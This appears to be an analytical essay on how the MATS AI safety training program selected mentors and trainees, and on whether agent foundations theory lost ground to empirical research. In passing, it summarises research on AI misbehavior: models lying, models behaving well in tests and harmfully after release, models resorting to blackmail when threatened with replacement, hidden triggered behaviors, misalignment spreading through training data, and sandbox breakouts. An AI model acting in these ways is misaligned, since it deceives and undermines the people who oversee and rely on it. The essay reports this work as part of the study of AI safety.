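MATS later did roughly what he suggested and named ten of the 12: Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez, Buck Shlegeris, Lee Sharkey, Marius Hobbhahn, Adam Gleave, Lawrence Chan, Lewis Hammond, Michael Aird and Alex Lawsen. The other two asked to stay anonymous. None of the ten is known mainly for agent foundations, so the specialist may be one of the anonymous two, or someone who listed it as a secondary interest. Naming them therefore meets only part of Habryka's objection, because readers can now judge most of the panel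 but still can't tell who represented agent foundations or how that person scored anyone.

Several advisors on the list were also current or former mentors, including Nanda and Sharkey. MATS said that it ignored advisors' ratings of themselves, but that rule can't remove people's tendency to think well of research like their own.

For Summer 2025 the ten named advisors stayed on and MATS added five more. Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld are cooperative AI researchers who had mentored in Winter 2023–24. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel is a mathematician interested in agent foundations and singular learning theory. Ben Garfinkel works on AI governance, and Nate Thomas helped found Redwood Research, which is best known for its work on control. The first three are theorists in a broad sense, so the additions improved theory's coverage on the panel.

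Competition for mentoring places remained stiff that summer. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 115 would-be mentors, of whom 57 took part, an acceptance rate of about 50%. This confirms the mentor count on Longterm Wiki. The rate for Winter 2026 was 27%. Without a breakdown of the Summer 2025 decisions by track, we can't tell whether the new advisors made a difference to theorists.

### Testing for channeling in Winter 2024–25

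MATS did publish such a breakdown for the previous winter. If the new process was reducing theory's share of the program, theorists should have had a lower chance of acceptance than other applicants, or fewer trainees once accepted. The category closest to theory is the agency track. The rates and ratios below are calculated from MATS's counts.

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Trainees | Trainees per mentor |
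|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |
| All tracks | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 | 2.0 |

The tracks add up to 86 applicants, one fewer than the 87 MATS reported overall.

Agency applicants did slightly worse than average. Six of the 15 became mentors, compared with between six and seven at the overall rate. If MATS had drawn its 38 mentors at random, the agency track would have had six or fewer a little under half the time. One more acceptance would have put the track above average, and three would have closed its gap with oversight and control.

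MATS turned away interpretability applicants most often. At the overall acceptance rate, 10 or 11 would have got in, but only seven did. A random draw would produce a number that low only about 7% of the time, and MATS's earlier decision that interpretability took up too much of the program is enough to explain it.

Half the panel worked on interpretability, yet interpretability had the lowest acceptance rate. Control had as many advisors, and it had the highest rate when grouped with oversight. The number of advisors in a field was evidently a poor predictor of how often its applicants were accepted. Having only one agent foundations advisor therefore doesn't show that the panel was hostile to the subject, though it does mean that fewer people could recognize a good agent foundations proposal.

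The agency track had a smaller share of the trainees than of the mentors. Its mentors had 1.7 trainees each, compared with 2.6 in interpretability, although governance mentors had fewer still. The track had ten trainees, but would have had 12 if its mentors had matched the average across all tracks, or 15 if they had matched those in interpretability.

This may reflect a low opinion of the agency mentors, but they may also have asked for fewer trainees. MATS set the numbers partly from how many trainees each mentor wanted, and some mentors declined places. A theorist who works through proofs with one or two people may not want five. Interpretability's average could be high largely because of one or two streams as big as Nanda's the winter before, which had ten trainees. Sharing trainees between mentors can also lower a track's ratio of trainees to mentors without any trainee getting less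 attention.

That winter, the agency track made up 17% of the applications to mentor, 16% of the mentors and 13% of the trainees. If it had kept its 17% share, it would have had about 13 trainees instead of ten, so the two selection steps could have reduced it by at most about three places.

The figures are much weaker evidence about agent foundations itself, because it was only one of the track's four subjects. Suppose five of the 15 agency applicants worked on agent foundations. If MATS accepted one of those five and five of the other ten, the acceptance rate for agent foundations would be 20%. If it accepted four of the five and two of the other ten, the rate would be 80%. In both cases the track's overall rate would be 40%.

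The figures also leave out theorists who never applied, whether because they expected a rejection, had no time or had lost interest in the program. They cover only one cohort, selected after the sharp fall in agent foundations mentors in 2023, when the executive still chose the mentors. They also cover only mentors, while channeling happens to trainees. Even if every theorist who applies to mentor gets a fair hearing, a great deal of channeling could still occur if far more prospective trainees want to work on theory than the accepted mentors can take.

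### What applicants wanted

Kidd came closest to publishing data on applicant demand in 2024, when he plotted the research interests of 1,331 applicants and 54 potential mentors for the Summer 2024 and Winter 2024–25 cohorts. He shared the plot in the discussion under Rocket and colleagues' retrospective and wrote that interpretability attracted the most interest from both groups. Interpretability was also due to get the most places in Summer 2024.

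The order matched, but MATS was not simply following demand. Its plan for that summer cut interpretability's share in favor of oversight and control, even though interpretability was still the most popular subject. This is the clearest case of MATS's selection going against what people wanted to work on, and both subjects were empirical.

MATS had about 90 places in Summer 2024. Even allowing that some of the 1,331 applicants were applying for the winter, it had far more applicants than places, so unmet demand for theory is weak evidence by itself that the program favored empirical work. If a tenth of both applicants and places had been in theory, about 133 people would have competed for nine places and more than 120 would have missed out, but empirical applicants would have faced the same odds. To show that the program favored empirical work, one would need evidence that theorists had worse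 odds than equally able applicants in other fields.

Applicants' stated interests also depend on what they think they can get. In the same discussion, a commenter argued that MATS partly determines a cohort's interests because it chooses both mentors and trainees. They were discussing governance and why so many trainees hoped to work at large AI developers. Kidd replied that most of these trainees were working on subjects in which those companies had leading teams. But he acknowledged that the selection pressure they had gone through to get in and work on their current agenda might partly explain their wish to stay with it.

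Kidd's main defense on governance was a shortage of mentors. MATS had approached seven hand-picked governance and strategy researchers for Summer 2023, and only one was interested. It later approached 25 and heard from seven more. This is a good defense for governance, because MATS looked for mentors and often failed to find them. The same defense would need a similar record of invitations and refusals to apply to agent foundations. In Winter 2024–25, MATS turned down nine of the 15 people who applied to mentor in the agency track, which suggests that the track as a whole did not lack willing mentors.

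Kidd also wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that MATS selects trainees to fit "established mentors' preferences" rather than for their original research ideas. An experimenter with an idea can usually find a mentor working on something similar, but a theorist with a new approach to agency may find only one suitable stream or none. Places elsewhere were also limited, because funders were moving away from agent foundations at the time.

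### Central review in 2026

In Summer 2024, applicants still dealt with MATS mentors more or less one at a time. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, one applicant reports that interviewers were most interested in two projects, a benchmark for making models forget dangerous knowledge and work on testing AI systems' autonomy. They asked much less about a more conceptual survey paper on AI deception. The applicant concluded that machine learning research close to the mentor's interests counted for much more than other experience. The interview preparation included reading on adversarial robustness and computing governance, so these were probably not theory mentors, who might well have asked about different things. Still, for someone undecided between theory and experiment, the lesson was that experimental work would create more opportunities.

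By the Autumn 2026 round, MATS had added a "centralized review period" to its selection process. Applicants who advanced then completed any further tests and interviews the streams required.

Applications for the Winter 2027 round closed on September 6, 2026, and the screening differs by track. Everyone first writes two long answers of roughly 200 to 600 words, answers some track-specific questions, names two referees and takes a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Empirical applicants who get through then take one or two standardized assessments of research taste and technical implementation, including a coding assessment of three to five hours. Only those who pass can apply to streams. Applicants to Theory and the other tracks skip these assessments and go straight to choosing streams. They answer each stream's own questions and may have to write a longer research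 proposal.

MATS doesn't ask theorists to prove that they can program, so it doesn't lose good mathematicians for that reason. In its call for that cohort, MATS also welcomed technical researchers without machine learning experience if they could show strong reasoning and research potential. It says strong candidates for the Theory track have come from mathematics, theoretical computer science, theoretical physics, formal philosophy and economic theory. It gives more weight to proven ability to do hard formal work, "ideally with written output we can read", than to background.

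It mentions formal reasoning such as proofs, probability, type theory (a formal language used in logic and programming) and dynamical systems (the mathematics of how things change over time). It also calls for people who can keep working on a problem when part of the work is finding the right formal statement. A 20-minute reasoning test can't measure much of this, so selection probably has to depend mostly on written work.

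That favors applicants who already have work to send. A mathematics student with a thesis or a good set of online essays has an advantage over an equally able student who has only done coursework. The singular learning theory stream is stricter than the track as a whole and looks for publications by default. Empirical applicants with thin research records are also at a disadvantage, but they can partly make up for it by doing well on a standardized coding assessment.

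Under central review, applicants must pass a general stage first, so a theorist can be turned down before any mentor considers the application. When applicants went directly to a mentor, a specialist could take a chance on an odd but promising application. If the reviewers at the general stage are generalists, they have to judge whether an unusual formal idea is deep or confused, which is hard even for specialists. Mentors still review the applications to their own streams that pass this stage, interview people if they wish and rank those they want.

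A final matching then uses both mentors' and applicants' rankings to decide the offers. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, written by someone who applied to both Empirical and Theory, describes this combination as typical of people interested in technical work. For such people, the matching itself could determine which kind of research they do. Suppose an applicant ranks an agent foundations stream first and an interpretability stream second. The agent foundations mentor has two places and ranks her third, while the interpretability mentor ranks her first. If the two people ahead of her accept, she spends the program, and perhaps a long extension, doing experiments. This is not unfair to her, since she asked for both streams, but the supply of places has moved her away from the theory she wanted to do. MATS could count how often this happens by comparing applicants' rankings with their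 placements.

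## Fellowship calls and the growth of research on model behavior

In 2022, only one MATS stream clearly focused on model behavior. By 2026, several did, as did parts of the fellowships run by Anthropic and by Constellation, a research center in Berkeley. Persona research, which explains or shapes a model's behavior through the character it presents, got its own stream later.

### The first streams

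The first home for research on model behavior was Owain Evans's stream, which SERI MATS listed for Winter 2022–23, the cohort in which agent foundations peaked. Three trainees from that cohort, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Alex Chan and Ilan Moscovitz, wrote a paper with Evans and others on detecting when language models lie. They prompted GPT-3.5 to lie about factual questions, then asked it a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions. They used logistic regression, which converts weighted answers into a probability, to estimate from the replies whether the model had just lied.

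Such a detector might use two questions (the numbers here are invented). It starts from a score of −0.5, adds 2 if the model answers yes to the first question and subtracts 1 if it answers yes to the second. A model that answers yes to the first and no to the second scores 1.5, and 1/(1 + *e*^−1.5) gives an 82% chance that it lied. The detector works without access to the model's internals or the true answer to the original question. According to MATS, the real detector was trained only on GPT-3.5's lies but also worked on models with other architectures, models fine-tuned to lie, and lies in realistic sales conversations.

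Another early project with Evans studied situational awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is a model and to tell whether it is being tested or deployed. A model with this awareness could behave well in safety tests and do harm after release. The researchers looked for an underlying ability that they could measure as models grew. According to MATS, they proposed "out-of-context reasoning", in which a model uses what it learned in training without a reminder in the prompt. A similar worry motivates Demski's agent foundations stream, but Demski wants a theory of when trust is justified, while Evans's group tried to measure an ability in existing models.

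Janus and Nicholas Kees Dupuis joined the mentor list in Summer 2023 with a more conceptual approach. In a 2022 post, Janus had proposed that a language model is best understood as a simulator of other things, including agents. A model trained to predict text will continue a villain's speech as the villain and a doctor's letter as the doctor, so its behavior depends on which character the text calls up. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, an introduction to the research that grew out of that post, says that Janus and Dupuis's agenda, "cyborgism", ran in 2023 at both SERI MATS and AI Safety Camp, another training program. Cyborgism was mainly about how people could do research together with such models. But the simulator idea is very close to the premise of later persona work, so that premise reached MATS through two mentors who had no particular commitment to running experiments. Neither was on the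 list for the following winter.

Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, also joined in Summer 2023 with an experimental stream. In MATS's *Aligning Language Models*, he offered projects on sycophancy, on tasks where larger models behave worse, and on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a bad trait for study. He wanted people who would enjoy spending 95% of their time coding and running experiments, and told applicants mainly interested in conceptual, theoretical or mathematical work that they would probably fit better in other streams. That advice was useful only if suitable streams existed, and the call for Winter 2023–24 had none in agent foundations.

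Trainees scored several project ideas that Perez had prepared, and he matched each person to one. Between two and four people worked full time on each project. Only trainees who had already led at least two machine learning projects had much room to define their own. Perez accepted applications only from people who thought there was at least a 25% chance they would want to continue full time after the program, typically for four to six months.

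The Summer 2023 list had six names that were not on the previous winter's, although one of them, Lee Sharkey, had mentored that winter. Three of the six, Perez, Janus and Dupuis, worked on model behavior. Six theorists, in the broad sense, had left the list since the winter. The lists are consistent with MATS deliberately replacing the theorists, but also with the theorists leaving for their own reasons and MATS filling the gaps with whoever was available.

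### One application, many projects

By 2026 much of this work took place in a joint stream, which MATS called the megastream in Summer 2026. People applied once and MATS considered them for all of its mentors, though they could name the ones they preferred. MATS said the stream's subjects included AI control, scalable oversight, model organisms, model internals, model welfare and security.

The matching resembles Perez's method on a larger scale. Anthropic runs an opening pitch session, trainees try out projects for about a week, and each trainee is then assigned one. Whoever pitched the project becomes the primary mentor and makes the main decisions at each milestone, and other supervisors can join as co-mentors. Everyone on a project meets weekly, and some groups also meet briefly each day without a mentor.

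In its Autumn 2026 call, MATS names the joint stream the "Anthropic Stream". It covers the same subjects, but the description no longer mentions pitches from researchers at OpenAI and Redwood, and applicants can't name preferred mentors. Redwood has a separate stream for control research, so the joint stream may have narrowed to Anthropic alone. The change may be less clear-cut, though, because one MATS page carries both descriptions.

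Trainees can pitch projects too. In principle these could be theoretical, but someone would have to supervise them, and all the mentors are there for empirical research on language models. What trainees learn therefore depends mostly on each season's pitches. If Anthropic's researchers pitched 25 projects on model organisms one season and five the next, the stream's public description would not need to change.

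MATS writes that progress in the Empirical track comes from hands-on work with real models "rather than reasoning from first principles alone". The organizers of the 2021 trial had said, in almost the same words, that trainees should reason from first principles. MATS now directs people who prefer that kind of reasoning to the Theory track, which had a handful of streams in 2026. Empirical is its largest track and the usual way into technical AI safety.

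### Calls from other programs

Constellation opened applications in late 2023 for the first Astra Fellowship, which had about 20 places and began in January 2024. Four of its advisors (Buck Shlegeris, Perez, Evan Hubinger and Evans) were also due to mentor at MATS that winter. Shlegeris, Perez and Evans were the only announced mentors who later dropped out of the MATS cohort. They may have decided that one program was enough. If so, some of the model behavior work that seems to disappear from MATS that winter had moved to Astra, a short distance away, and the MATS lists understate how much of it newcomers were learning.

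Commenters on Constellation's call noticed at the time that Astra had no theorists. One said the advisors covered a narrower range of subjects than expected. Constellation replied that it might add a few more, and that some advisors had chosen not to appear on its website. Another commenter listed John Wentworth, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski in agent foundations, and David Dalrymple in formal models of the world, as missing, but thought that very few such researchers existed and that they might not be in a position to advise anyone. If so, the shortage would justify their absence from the list, and any new program that wanted theory mentors would face the same problem.

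Anthropic launched its own fellowship in December 2024, with room for 10 to 15 people for six months. The first call is the most informative because Anthropic cited earlier research as examples of each research area. Excluding work listed as past collaborations, there are 18 examples. Eight study how models behave. Of these, five are about model organisms and related failures, such as models trained to hide a bad behavior until a trigger appears, and three are about what models can report about themselves and whether they will trade points for stipulated pleasure or pain. Of the other ten, six are about robustness and control, two about interpretability and two about scalable oversight.

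Anthropic says more than 200 people have since taken part. The program now lasts four months, and Anthropic explicitly describes its questions as empirical. Here too, mentors pitch ideas, and trainees choose one and shape it.

OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship for outside researchers in April 2026. Its priorities are broader than Anthropic's. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that OpenAI prefers "empirically grounded and technical" work. The program overlaps with Constellation's, since two OpenAI researchers and one from Anthropic are listed as Astra mentors through fellowships their companies run jointly with Constellation.

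| Call | Start | Subjects named |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first call | March 2025 | Adversarial robustness, dangerous capability evaluations, scalable oversight, with examples from other areas |
| Anthropic, latest call | January 2027 | Scalable oversight, adversarial robustness and control, model organisms, mechanistic interpretability, security, model welfare |
| Constellation, Astra empirical stream | September 2026 | Alignment, control, model evaluations, scalable oversight |
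| OpenAI | September 2026 | Safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy-preserving methods, oversight of agents, severe misuse |

None of these lists includes agent foundations, personas or character. "Alignment" in the Astra list could cover any of them, but Astra's structure leaves little room for theory. It has one stream for empirical research and another for strategy and governance. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* calls for strong Python skills, and applicants take a coding test in the second stage. A mathematician who can't program would have to enter through the strategy and governance stream, for which Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists 34 mentors. They include Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper, two of the four people who wrote the paper on forecasts that affect their own outcomes.

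Fellowship funding also suits experimenters better. Astra pays a stipend of $8,400 a month and offers empirical trainees up to about $15,000 a month for computing. At that maximum, computing makes up almost two-thirds of the support, and someone proving theorems would hardly use it. Anthropic offers about the same amount for computing.

### When personas and character appear

Researchers used the word "persona" before it appeared in the fellowship calls. MATS's six track descriptions for Summer 2025 don't contain it, although they include questions about deception, goals and agency.

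The MATS stream that most directly names research on model behavior belongs to David Africa, a research scientist at Resolution. On his stream page, *David Africa*, he says he works mainly on "model motivations, personas, character training, awareness". The page is undated, but it mentions recent incidents of models breaking out of sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them), which suggests it was written in 2026.

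In one persona project on his list, a trainee would put models into open-ended environments, such as the factory-building game Factorio, and try to predict their choices from evidence about their character, including personality questionnaires, self-descriptions, and readings of their internal activity. The trainee would then try to infer the models' character from their choices. If a model scores as cautious on a questionnaire but gambles its resources in the game, either the questionnaire is a poor measure or the model's character changes with its surroundings.

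In another project, trainees would train a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning and check whether it had also picked up unintended habits, such as exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. A third, "Open Character Training Part 2", would improve on what Africa considers the default method for giving a model a chosen character. He hopes the result could help make models more averse to risk, for example. Trainees would make many small design decisions and do many training runs.

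Africa expects applicants to have led at least one research project and to be able to set up their own tools. He says he would also supervise well-motivated, tractable ideas outside his list. All the listed projects need existing models, though, so none would suit a philosopher interested in what a persona *is*.

Some trainees have approached that question philosophically. MATS lists a trainee's paper on how to tell one AI individual from another. If a single model is holding a million conversations, there could be one individual, a million, or one for each character the model plays. The paper defends three views as the strongest candidates. One is that the individual is a "virtual instance", roughly a running conversation, because the model's attention mechanism carries something like psychological connections from one word to the next. The other two define individuals partly by persona.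 The theory depends on experimental findings, since the paper sets out three hypotheses about what inside a model underlies its personas.

### What trainees published

In one successful project on model behavior, trainees in Anthropic's program placed 16 leading models from several companies in simulated corporate settings where they could read sensitive information and send email on their own. Some models learned that the company planned to replace them or that its goals conflicted with theirs, and models from several developers then took harmful actions, including blackmail. Because the behavior appeared across developers, it is hard to attribute to one company's training. However, the researchers designed the scenarios to put the models under pressure, so the results show that such behavior is possible but are weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

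The second project studied subliminal learning. A "teacher" model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behavior passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers rigorously filtered the data. The transfer happened only when teacher and student came from the same base model.

A toy example helps explain that last condition. A model has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0, and making it love owls moves both to 1. On an unrelated task its output is *a* + *b*, so this teacher model outputs 2 and an untrained copy outputs 0. Standard training corrects the copy's error by raising both numbers equally until each is 1. The copy now has the owl settings, although the task had nothing to do with owls. A different model that starts with *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 already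 outputs 2, so the same training doesn't change it. The example proves nothing about real networks, which have billions of such numbers, but it shows how a trait can pass between models through data that has no visible connection with it.

MATS's trainees had been doing related work since the first winter. Meg Tong was the trainee on the sycophancy paper, and Perez was its senior author. The team tested the five assistants on four kinds of free-form writing task. In data on which answers people prefer, they found that an answer was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. People and preference models, which developers train to predict human ratings, sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. Optimizing answers to score well with a preference model sometimes made them less truthful. The paper therefore measured sycophancy and also identified a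 possible cause that developers could address.

By MATS's count in August 2026, the sycophancy paper had 757 citations and the paper on steering Llama 2 had 671. The forecasting paper, a theoretical result from the same winter, had 11. Citations measure attention rather than importance, and papers on language models have a far larger pool of researchers who might cite them. A newcomer who needs a visible result within a few months may not care whether citations reflect importance. Experimental papers can also get little attention. A study of the goals inside a maze-solving network, also from that winter, had 22 citations.

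### From theory into model behavior

The maze study came from the group of Alex Turner, who is the best-documented case of a theorist moving toward model behavior. The trainees Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer worked with Turner and others to test whether a network trained to reach target squares in mazes had something like the situation-dependent drives that shard theory describes. They found that the network pursued different goals depending on the context, and they identified 11 internal channels that tracked where the target was. Altering those channels let them partly control where the network went.

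Turner's group then applied a similar idea to language models. In one method, they recorded a model's internal activity on the word "Love", subtracted its activity on "Hate", and added the difference back while the model was writing, which made its text more positive. Nina Panickssery and three other trainees developed a more systematic version with Turner and Hubinger. For a behavior such as giving factual answers, they collected *n* pairs of examples, one showing the behavior and one showing its opposite, and computed the average difference in activity:

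*v* = (1/*n*) Σ (*a*ᵢ⁺ − *a*ᵢ⁻)

*a*ᵢ⁺ is the model's activity on the positive example in pair *i*, and *a*ᵢ⁻ is its activity on the negative one. Adding *c* times *v* at every position after the user's prompt strengthens the behavior if *c* is positive and weakens it if *c* is negative. In Llama 2, this changed behavior significantly even after fine-tuning or careful prompting, and reduced the model's abilities only slightly.

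A theorist's own hypothesis led his group into experiments, and his trainees followed. This could have happened without pressure from any funder or program. In 2026 MATS still invites "theory-minded" trainees to help the group formalize shard theory, but the achievements it advertises are methods such as steering vectors.

Johannes Treutlein's move from the theoretical forecasting paper to stress-testing at Anthropic was clearer, since stress-testing is probably closer to model behavior than to any other branch of empirical work. Two of his co-authors on the paper, Oesterheld and Cooper, now mentor in Astra's strategy stream.

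Martín Soto took part in Astra and now works at the UK's AI Security Institute. He recalls conversations at Constellation that ranged from "theoretical alignment to frontier governance", even though no listed advisor specialized in agent foundations.

Others left theory for work unrelated to model behavior. Thomas Larsen left for AI policy, then moved to forecasting, and is now listed as a mentor by both MATS and Astra. He told MATS that he had taken up infra-Bayesianism because he liked mathematics and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. He developed one through the program. Both his mentors worked in agent foundations, so it seems unlikely that experimenters drew him away.

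These examples cover only a few people whose careers are public, and none of them says that a shortage of theory places forced the move. The clearest evidence of channeling would come from people who applied for theory, took an empirical place and stayed in it, but people rarely write testimonials about that.

Some theorists have also joined this work without leaving theory. One 2026 MATS stream, cross-listed under Theory and Empirical, uses simplified mathematical models to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior causes it to behave badly in many other situations. The mentors want applicants with a background in statistical physics or nonlinear dynamics. Owain Evans lists emergent misalignment among his current interests on his home page, so experimenters and theorists are now training newcomers on the same phenomenon.

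### How much of the growth was model behavior

MATS counts model behavior work under other categories in its published shares, so any estimate has to come from the stream descriptions. The table sorts 17 empirical streams by main subject. Sixteen are from MATS's Summer and Autumn 2026 pages, and the other is Africa's. The table leaves out streams that MATS also lists under Theory and counts the megastream and the Anthropic Stream as one stream.

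| Main subject | Streams | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Control, oversight and monitoring | 5 | Redwood; two Google DeepMind streams; black-box monitors for scheming |
| Model behavior | 5 | Science of scheming; secret loyalties; Africa's stream |
| Capability evaluations and security | 3 | Dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry; cybersecurity benchmarks |
| Interpretability | 2 | Neel Nanda; Arthur Conmy |
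| Mixed | 2 | The joint stream; shard theory |

The secret loyalties stream studies models that covertly work for someone other than their user. The two model behavior streams missing from the examples are the weakest cases, since both could count as evaluations. One measures how prone models are to scheming, and the other runs the AI Village, where agents from different companies pursue real-world goals together for long periods. Model behavior therefore accounts for three to five of the 17 streams, or 18% to 29%. At five, it is about level with control and oversight. The sample is incomplete, since MATS lists more than 30 Empirical streams for Winter 2027.

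Four of the 15 mentors announced for Summer 2023 worked on model behavior, or four of ten if the theorists and the forecaster are excluded. Mentors and streams are different units and the numbers are very small, but there is no evidence here that model behavior grew faster than the rest of the empirical program after 2023. It more likely gained its share early, in the cohort where agent foundations was losing share, and then grew along with everything else.

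Shares of trainees are harder to estimate because the joint stream is so large and its projects are not public in advance. Suppose a cohort has 100 empirical trainees, with 40 in the joint stream and the other 60 spread evenly across the remaining 16 streams. About 19 of those 60 would be in model behavior. The total would be 23 if a tenth of the joint stream's projects were also about model behavior, and 39 if half were. Interpretability also has more trainees than two average streams would, because Nanda's is unusually large. His stream now includes questions such as why a model took a worrying action.

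Only one of the 17 streams has persona work as a main subject. The share of trainees doing it can't be measured, because the call would not show a character project inside the joint stream. Whatever that share is, persona work arrived far too late to explain why agent foundations lost its mentors in 2023.

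## What employers and funders asked of new researchers

A trainee's choice of stream affects which jobs and grants they can compete for afterward. If nearly all the paid work is experimental, someone who likes theory and experiment equally has a good reason to train as an experimenter, even when a theory place is open. Training programs have a similar incentive, because they want their trainees to find work. In early 2024 and again in late 2025, MATS interviewed employers and funders about the people they needed. After the first round, it decided to favor experimenters.

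### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

The 2024 round consisted of 31 anonymous interviews, each 30 minutes to two hours long, with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and policy experts. That May, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams, Jones and colleagues, merged the interviews into a single account of what the field wanted, so readers can't tell who held which view. It sorted researchers into three types.

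Iterators are strong experimenters who get results quickly and use each one to choose the next experiment. Ethan Perez is the main example, and Neel Nanda is another. Connectors, such as Evan Hubinger, Alex Turner and Buck Shlegeris, are conceptual thinkers who link experiments to theory. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

Agent foundations researchers don't fit any of these types well. Most Connectors can design and run experiments, but unlike the other types, they choose experiments on the basis of a theory. In a footnote, yams and colleagues explain that jobs and funding were mostly for "prosaic" safety work, which deals with AI built by roughly today's methods, and that they saw few openings for theorists outside it. Demand for agent foundations researchers was therefore probably lower than demand for Connectors.

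| Employer or funder | Wanted most | Wanted less |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI developers | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical nonprofits and companies with under 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical nonprofits and companies with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Universities | Iterators | Connectors, though universities rated them higher than large developers or small organizations did |
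| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

Large developers had a backlog of experiments to run. Most small organizations had formed around one Connector's idea and wanted people to carry it out. Few employers of any size were looking for another Connector, though most would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of good ideas. Discussing the findings, a member of the MATS team recalled that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

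One commenter objected that asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. If 20 Connectors each founded an organization and hired nine people, they would make up 10% of the 200 people employed and set all 20 research agendas, but none of the 180 vacancies would be for a Connector. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organizations.

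If Connectors usually get paid posts by founding organizations, funders matter more to them than employers do. In a separate discussion that spring, one commenter guessed that $300,000 would pay for three people and their computing for about nine months. Kidd thought this was somewhat low, and said that many MATS alumni trying to start projects had struggled to raise money. The funders MATS interviewed wanted more proposals in a few established directions and fewer speculative new agendas. These directions included the agendas of MATS mentors, so MATS's choice of mentors could also affect which independent projects got funding.

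MATS concluded that it should weight its intake toward Iterators, avoid selecting against Amplifiers, and give Connectors an environment where they could develop by talking to other researchers. It favored Iterators partly because they are easier to identify, train and place. A program can compare two Iterators by their papers, their code or how fast they finish a programming test. Interviewees mostly thought that recognizing a good Connector took several experts and weeks of conversation.

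This is the closest MATS has come to describing channeling in its own program. It noted that many aspiring Connectors were applying but few employers wanted them, and it chose to favor a different type of applicant. But MATS worried that inexperienced applicants might not be able to refine their ideas or find work, so turning some of them away may have been kind. The decision came a year after the number of agent foundations mentors dropped, so it can't have caused that drop.

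### What had changed by late 2025

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Iterators were still the first choice for technical research, but most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years because AI would do more of the routine experimental work. Interviewees' predictions in 2024 had shown no consistent trend.

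Organizations also expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. A newcomer who trained as an Iterator because of the 2024 findings could therefore lose some of the advantage of that training early in their career.

The meaning of "Connector" had also shifted. In 2024 it meant someone who linked experiments to theory, but in the later account Connectors "create entirely new research paradigms". This makes them sound rarer and more valuable, so part of the increase may come from the wording. In the discussion, MATS said the large developers wanted someone more like a cross between a Connector and an Iterator, or an Iterator with exceptional judgment about what to research. A mathematician who doesn't run experiments would not fit that description. MATS also said it had not formally checked how well its 2024 findings had held up.

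The interviews also show why a mentor matters after the program ends. Senior researchers had little time to supervise anyone, so organizations preferred people who needed minimal guidance. They gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate or hearing a strong endorsement from a colleague they knew, ahead of credentials, job interviews and even publications. A trainee in agent foundations would ideally get that endorsement from a theorist whom employers know, but MATS had far fewer such theorists to offer than in 2022. The fall in mentors probably left newcomers with fewer references as well as fewer places.

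MATS relayed six suggestions for training programs, including practice in large shared codebases, structured evaluations written by mentors, and placements in government. None is about mathematics or formal theory. The closest is a call for broad strategic knowledge, including the ability to model AI development from first principles.

### Where trainees hoped to work

Before a career fair in the winter of 2023–24, MATS asked trainees which organizations they most wanted to see there. Only 23 of the 63 trainees answered, and their top three were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Kidd cautioned that the survey was about who should attend the fair and gave little evidence of whether trainees would rather start something of their own. The results also depended on which employers MATS included, and it had apparently forgotten Microsoft.

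Akash, a commenter who works in AI policy, found the ranking striking. He suspected that most trainees would do more good at a government AI safety institute, METR (a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do), or new organizations. He thought people's research interests made them want to work at the large developers, but that wanting to work there also shaped their interests. He cited the ERA fellowship, which planned to put two-thirds of its fellows on governance and technical governance, as evidence that a program could choose a different mix.

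Nanda, who noted that he was biased because he worked at Google DeepMind, defended the trainees' preferences subject by subject. He said the large developers had some of the best teams in interpretability, the most common subject that winter. He thought oversight research generally needed a lot of computing and access to the most advanced models. He considered METR and the government institutes solid options for evaluations, but said they did little else. He also thought large developers were especially good places for early-career researchers to learn engineering. His argument assumed that trainees wanted to stay in the subject of their MATS project, which in his experience was often but not always true.

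Kidd suggested causes that didn't depend on MATS. Some people wanted to solve alignment themselves and saw evaluations or policy as leaving the hard part to others. The large developers probably offered better pay and working conditions than most policy jobs. He also thought AI risk tended to attract people already suited to technical work, so MATS mostly recruited people who would have had technical careers anyway.

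Nanda's argument explains why someone trained in interpretability would want to work at Anthropic, but not why 44% of the trainees were in interpretability, which is where Akash thought MATS had the most influence. If people usually look for work in the subject they trained in, a program that changes its mentors will change where its trainees want to work.

Other figures from Kidd imply that roughly 32% of all trainees had a mentor at a large developer. Mentors rated each trainee's commitment to reducing AI risk out of 10, and about 15% of trainees scored 5 or lower. Of those, 63% had a mentor at a large developer, compared with 27% of the other trainees (0.15 × 63% + 0.85 × 27% ≈ 32%). That is enough for mentors to have influenced the ranking, but many trainees with other mentors may have named the same three companies. Asking trainees where they want to work both before and after the program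 would help show whether mentors influenced their answers.

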